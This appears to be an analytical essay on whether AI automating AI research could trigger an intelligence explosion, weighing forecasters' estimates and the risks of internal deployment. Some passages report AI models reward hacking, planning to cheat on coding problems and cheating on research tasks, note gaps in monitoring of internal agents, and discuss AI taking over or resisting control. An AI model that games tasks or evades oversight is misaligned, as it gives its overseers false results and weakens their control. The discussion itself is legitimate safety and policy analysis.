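When one part of a process speeds up, the time taken by the other parts limits how much faster the whole can get, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research team's time and AI makes it eight times faster. The team then needs 60% of its old time for everything else and 5% for coding, so it works about 1.5 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the team would be only 1.7 times faster. The remaining time goes to choosing experiments, waiting for them to run, interpreting the results and checking the code.

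Agents still seem weak at some of this remaining work. In one test, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short of doing the research itself.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, and had various models suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. In November 2025 the best model beat the human's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 a newer one did so 64% of the time. But this selection favoured the models, because the human had chosen badly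 each time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models' judgement is improving, but it is still well short of a good researcher's best judgement.

Anthropic replies that good judgement may matter less than people assume, because big ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could greatly speed up progress while people still choose the direction.

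In a related reply, the AI Futures Project says it expects automation to come in stages, with coding first and then research taste, the ability to pick the right experiments and learn the right lessons from them. Faster coding brings AI with better taste sooner. This forecast doesn't require AI to master every kind of remote work first, and it doesn't assume that automating coding alone would produce an explosion. That is why the largest speed-ups in *AI 2027* come only after AI has mastered coding.

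The strongest evidence for this reply came in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, which would mean that AI alone had raised the pace by a factor of 1.5 to 2. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted some of the material. A few days later, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, and METR's finding is consistent with this.

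A doubling of research speed is compatible with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If labour and compute matter equally and can replace each other moderately well (σ = 1), four times the labour on the same chips doubles the speed. The doubling is harder to reconcile with Google's finding. The two companies may differ in how well they use AI or in how they measure progress. METR's estimate also covers only about a year at one company, and some of the faster progress could have come from more chips or a few lucky ideas. Even so, the estimate is the best evidence so far against the skeptics' expectation that AI would have to transform ordinary work before it sped up its own development.

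### Missing abilities and cheaper copies

Research may speed up for a while and then stall on the tasks that AI can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by separating two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. In the model, the tasks depend on one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so neglecting some of them slows research as a whole.

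The table applies Tadepalli's formula to a few cases. Each entry is a company's research capacity as a multiple of what its human staff could do alone.

| Share of research tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff's | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | about 370 |

If AI still cannot do half the tasks, running ten times as many AI copies on the same chips raises capacity only from 4.3 to 5.5. This illustrates the skeptics' argument that a vast population of AI coders achieves little if people still have to do the other half of the work. But AI that can do more tasks also needs enough computing power to do them. If AI supplies ten times as much labour as the human staff, capacity can never exceed 11, however many tasks AI learns. An explosion on fixed chips therefore requires AI to keep learning new tasks and to keep needing less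 computing power per copy.

Tadepalli estimates that capability is improving easily fast enough to sustain the feedback loop. Each doubling of cumulative research input raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold, but raises efficiency only about 2.1-fold, barely more than the doubling the loop needs. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations. On these estimates, missing abilities can hold research back, as the skeptics say, but the cost of running AI copies is more likely to stop an explosion. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could stop an explosion sooner.

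In METR's tests, the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's estimate for capability uses this trend and assumes that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Erdil would dispute that assumption. It is reasonable if long research tasks are hard mainly because they are long, but if they are also vaguer and messier than METR's tasks, the share left to people will shrink more slowly.

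A record of which research tasks AI can do would be better evidence. Anthropic has sorted its work on building models into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5, though the ratings are its staff's judgements.

### The tests Besiroglu proposed

In April 2025, Patel asked what would change the skeptics' minds, and Besiroglu named two developments. In the first, an AI system would download a video game released after its training ended and play it to the end. It would have to interpret moving images, learn the rules as it went and pursue a goal for many hours, with no online guides to recall from training. Claude could explain how to get through a cave in *Pokémon Red*, a game covered in detail online, but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played.

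Besiroglu's other test was revenue. If OpenAI earned around $500 billion, he would change his view considerably, because customers would be paying for AI to do a large amount of ordinary work. Revenue of $100 billion, which he already gave perhaps a 40% chance, would change his view much less. Erdil observed that people spend trillions of dollars on oil, yet oil doesn't transform the economy any further.

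A model could write nearly all of a company's code without passing either test, so the figures from AI companies don't show whether a model would pass. The game is the better test of the breadth-of-job argument because it requires the abilities that the skeptics think research shares with ordinary work. If AI automated all of AI research but still couldn't finish an unfamiliar game, the skeptics would have been wrong about what research requires.

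## What the doubts imply for risk inside AI companies

If the skeptics are right about chips, data and the breadth of a researcher's job, no company's private AI can get many years ahead of what the public has. That would undermine much of the four-premise case for treating internal deployment as the greatest near-term danger. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett do not seem to have discussed internal deployment by name, so this conclusion is inferred from their premises.

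### From broad progress to a smaller private lead

If better AI requires more chips, a company needs a lot of money to get ahead, and the obvious way to earn it is to sell its AI. If better AI also requires new data, selling helps with that too, because customers supply some of it. Erdil told Patel in 2025 that this is one reason companies want many people to use their models. OpenAI, for example, sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better, which gives it data it couldn't collect in private. A company that hid its best model would give up the revenue and data from selling it.

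Companies that sell AI widely also change the economy visibly. In their article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett call this kind of change "diffuse and salient". Automation is diffuse when it transforms a large share of the economy rather than mainly research jobs, and salient when most people notice it, for example because many workers lose their jobs. They expect several disruptive waves of automation before AI produces explosive growth or medical progress. They conclude that public opinion will shift profoundly during those waves, so policymakers shouldn't assume that current attitudes toward AI will last. They also advise individuals to plan for AI taking over jobs gradually, over years or decades.

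In the 2025 interview, Besiroglu came closest to addressing internal risk when he said that if the change happens inside a few laboratories, their idiosyncratic decisions will have a very large impact. He expects many organisations to bring it about instead, and economic forces to matter more than any laboratory's preferences. Erdil agreed that a software-only singularity would be different, because one person's preferences could have far more influence.

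*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and that engineers will get only one try at making it safe. Barnett and his co-authors reply that engineers normally make a technology safe by releasing it, finding faults and fixing them. They expect AI to go through a long middle stage in which, much like Microsoft today, it is powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but can't take over the world. Their argument depends on gradual progress. In an explosion lasting a year, the middle stage might take only weeks, inside one company, with no customers to report faults.

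*Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a company could earn revenue from weaker models while its strongest ones do research. Its author guesses that an intelligence explosion might cost $10 billion to $100 billion, though the full range runs from $70 million to $2 trillion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025 alone. AI workers would also make secrets easier to keep, since a company can monitor them constantly and erase their memories. Outsiders could see data centres being built, but most of the construction would come before the explosion, and a data centre full of research agents looks much like one that serves customers. The author still thinks a secret explosion is "somewhat unlikely", partly because training may require customers' data and foreign spies would probably find out.

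A company might even make money from internal deployment, by using its models to trade or discover drugs. *How the AI labs make profit maybe eventually* predicts that companies will do this and concludes that people worried about AI should focus on internal use. The author credits Erdil with two of the examples, but not the conclusion.

The need for data is also less of an obstacle than it seems. Erdil conceded in 2025 that the feedback loop could in principle run on much less than the whole world economy, though he thought wide deployment would be more efficient. A government or company in a hurry might accept the inefficiency. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does all the research, it will fairly quickly stop needing so much data.

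The public may not respond well even if change is visible. Erdil told Patel that the political reaction was hard to forecast and would differ between countries. Besiroglu thought there could be deep support for automation, since many people would gain from it. Someone who sees AI taking over office work still can't see what agents are doing on a company's research computers. The skeptics' premises therefore give more support to the claim that a private lead will stay small than to the claim that outsiders will keep it safe.

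### How likely the forecasters think an explosion is

The skeptics never ruled out a software explosion. Erdil gave it about a 10% chance in April 2025, and in November 2026 he gave Patel a higher figure for a much shorter period. The AI Futures Project also revised its forecasts that month (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports the estimate of another researcher, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board.

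| Forecaster | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Within ten years, algorithmic progress becomes ten times faster for at least a few consecutive months, while the stock of compute no more than doubles | About 10% |
| Davidson, 2025 | Five orders of magnitude of progress within one year | 10–40% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Within three years, a software-only singularity, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months | 10–20% |
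| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Before 2028, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Within a year, superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | About 33% |

These events differ greatly in size. If software efficiency normally triples each year, five orders of magnitude is about ten and a half years of progress, so Davidson's event is roughly a tenfold acceleration that lasts a full year. Erdil's 2025 event could be much smaller. Three months at ten times the normal pace would produce two and a half years of progress, or about a 16-fold gain in efficiency. His 2026 event is nearly as large as Davidson's and takes half the time, although Erdil offered the numbers only as a rough illustration. The last two forecasts in the table are about what AI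 can do, and AI could reach those levels with the help of new chips.

Despite these differences, Erdil has clearly moved towards his opponents. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 3% for any three years. He now gives 10 to 20% for three years, and for an event at least as extreme. In his written summary, Patel words the question differently, as whether, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. He puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%, and says neither man thinks this is a huge difference.

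Erdil and Kokotajlo are still far apart on dates. In Epoch AI's published conversation *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled that their timelines had differed by a factor of about ten in November 2023. He added that some of his predictions, including those about mathematics, had been too conservative. In April 2025, his median date for AI that can do all remote work was around 2045, and his median for full automation is now 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so Erdil's timeline is still around ten times as long as Kokotajlo's.

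Erdil also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online shop for games. Such an AI would pass Besiroglu's test of an unfamiliar game. Erdil's median of 2040 implies that he expects many obstacles to remain after that.

The skeptics doubt an explosion partly because they doubt that automation will come early. In 2025, Patel asked how likely a software-only singularity would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027. Besiroglu answered "quite high", because there would be so little time to build chips that most of the progress would have to come from software. So if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, an explosion is likely by Besiroglu's own reasoning.

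All of that project's forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, thought it had only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

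In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought forward Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI had made progress 1.7 times faster. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. Such a large miss is reason to take the new evidence seriously and to trust the forecasting model less.

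### What a 10 to 20% chance justifies

A rough calculation suggests that the remaining disagreement matters little to whether auditors should be put inside AI companies. Suppose an explosion could at worst kill all 8 billion people alive, and that the auditors cost $10 billion over three years. Erdil has used $10 million as a high estimate of the value of a life, so that cost equals the value of 1,000 lives. If the chance of an explosion is 15%, the auditors are worth having if they lower the chance that an explosion would kill everyone by about one in a million. At 50%, one in four million is enough. Nobody can estimate risks finely enough to tell these two thresholds apart, so anyone who thinks auditors would help at all should reach the same answer at either probability.

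Pausing AI development would do far more harm. Erdil told Patel that each year of delay might cause 100 million deaths or more, because people would die before better medicine could save them. If the chance of an explosion is 15%, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance that the explosion kills everyone by more than 8 percentage points to be worth it. If the chance is 50%, the threshold is 2.5 points. Erdil's figure looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes. Using that number lowers the thresholds to 5 and 1.5 points.

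Erdil argued that opposing faster AI requires putting great weight on the distant future, but the calculation counts only people alive today and still supports a pause if it would reduce the risk by several percentage points. He also doubts that a pause would reduce the risk. He said researchers in 2016 could have worked on AI safety for years with that year's computing power and discovered almost nothing that later proved useful. If safety research needs large models as much as he thinks, a pause could do a lot of harm and achieve little, however likely an intelligence explosion is.

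### Which dangers need an explosion

Without an explosion in AI progress, a company could not build a private lead of many years, lose control of AI during the explosion, or let a few people seize power with AI that is years ahead of everyone else's. If the chance of an explosion is 15% rather than 50%, these risks shrink by about the same proportion.

The dangers that METR listed in 2025, such as theft and misuse by employees, exist at today's pace of AI progress. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists foreign governments among the possible attackers. A lead of a few months is enough to make a model worth stealing, or worth misusing against outsiders with weaker tools.

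A recent example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but made available only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already been available inside the company for at least six weeks, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Four months after internal use began, Anthropic had still not released it to the public. This is evidence against the idea that a company must sell its best model widely. It also fits the skeptics' view that private leads last months, but a thief who took the model during those months would have had a powerful hacking tool that most defenders lacked.

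AI agents can also be faulty without an intelligence explosion. OpenAI built a model to work on its own for very long periods, and it disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. During limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI says it could identify the problems because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. Such monitoring can't be taken for granted, since METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's oversight of its internal agents had gaps.

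The skeptics have reason to take this danger seriously. Barnett and his co-authors think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems. One of their examples is reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing the task as intended. If an agent does this in a company's research, staff could get false results about whether the next model is safe.

One danger would exist even if automating research didn't speed it up. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a note from the AI Futures Project, argues that the AI that does a company's research will determine the goals of the more powerful AI it builds. A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could therefore pass those goals on. A shortage of chips that kept research from speeding up would give people longer to notice this, but wouldn't prevent it. If the skeptics' other argument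 is right, and AI won't be able to do all of a researcher's job for many years, the danger would come later.

The likelihood of an explosion also affects whether companies should delay releasing strong models. The note's author tentatively recommends that they not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, because a wide gap between internal and public models leaves society unable to see or respond to what is coming. For models nearly able to automate AI research, the author would prefer public release before internal research use. If an explosion is unlikely, that argument weakens, and a delay gives defenders time to fix their software with little downside. The author grants that delaying release probably reduces short-term misuse.

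### Preparing, pausing or waiting

Forethought's researchers reply to the skeptics that an intelligence explosion, once it begins, could leave too little time to prepare. They also worry that a small group could use AI to seize power. Today, anyone who wants to take over a company or country needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. AI workers could make that cooperation unnecessary.

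Erdil is wary of detailed plans. In the 2025 interview he cited the British government before the Second World War, which expected more casualties from bombing in the first few weeks than the country suffered in six years. He would prefer better institutions that can adapt as they learn. This is a good argument against fixing a detailed response now, and also an argument for auditors and reporting rules, because institutions can't adapt to something they don't know about.

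Kokotajlo told Patel that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong.

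In the November discussion, Erdil said it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo also discussed whether misalignment would itself slow down AI's self-improvement. It plausibly would, because agents that cheat on research tasks produce results that later work can't build on, and a company would have to fix the cheating to keep progressing. But this protects only against misalignment that makes AI worse at research, not against an AI that does excellent research in order to gain power later.

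Erdil and Patel also disagreed about how well future AI systems will treat people and how much it matters that current ones mostly seem nice. In 2025 Erdil said the preferences of existing AI systems were probably the biggest argument against a takeover. Patel answered that OpenAI had caught models planning to cheat on coding problems, and Erdil compared them to students who find the answer key on the back of a test. Part of the skeptics' calm therefore comes from trust in how AI systems will behave, and no one can judge whether that trust is justified from evidence about chips or the speed of research.
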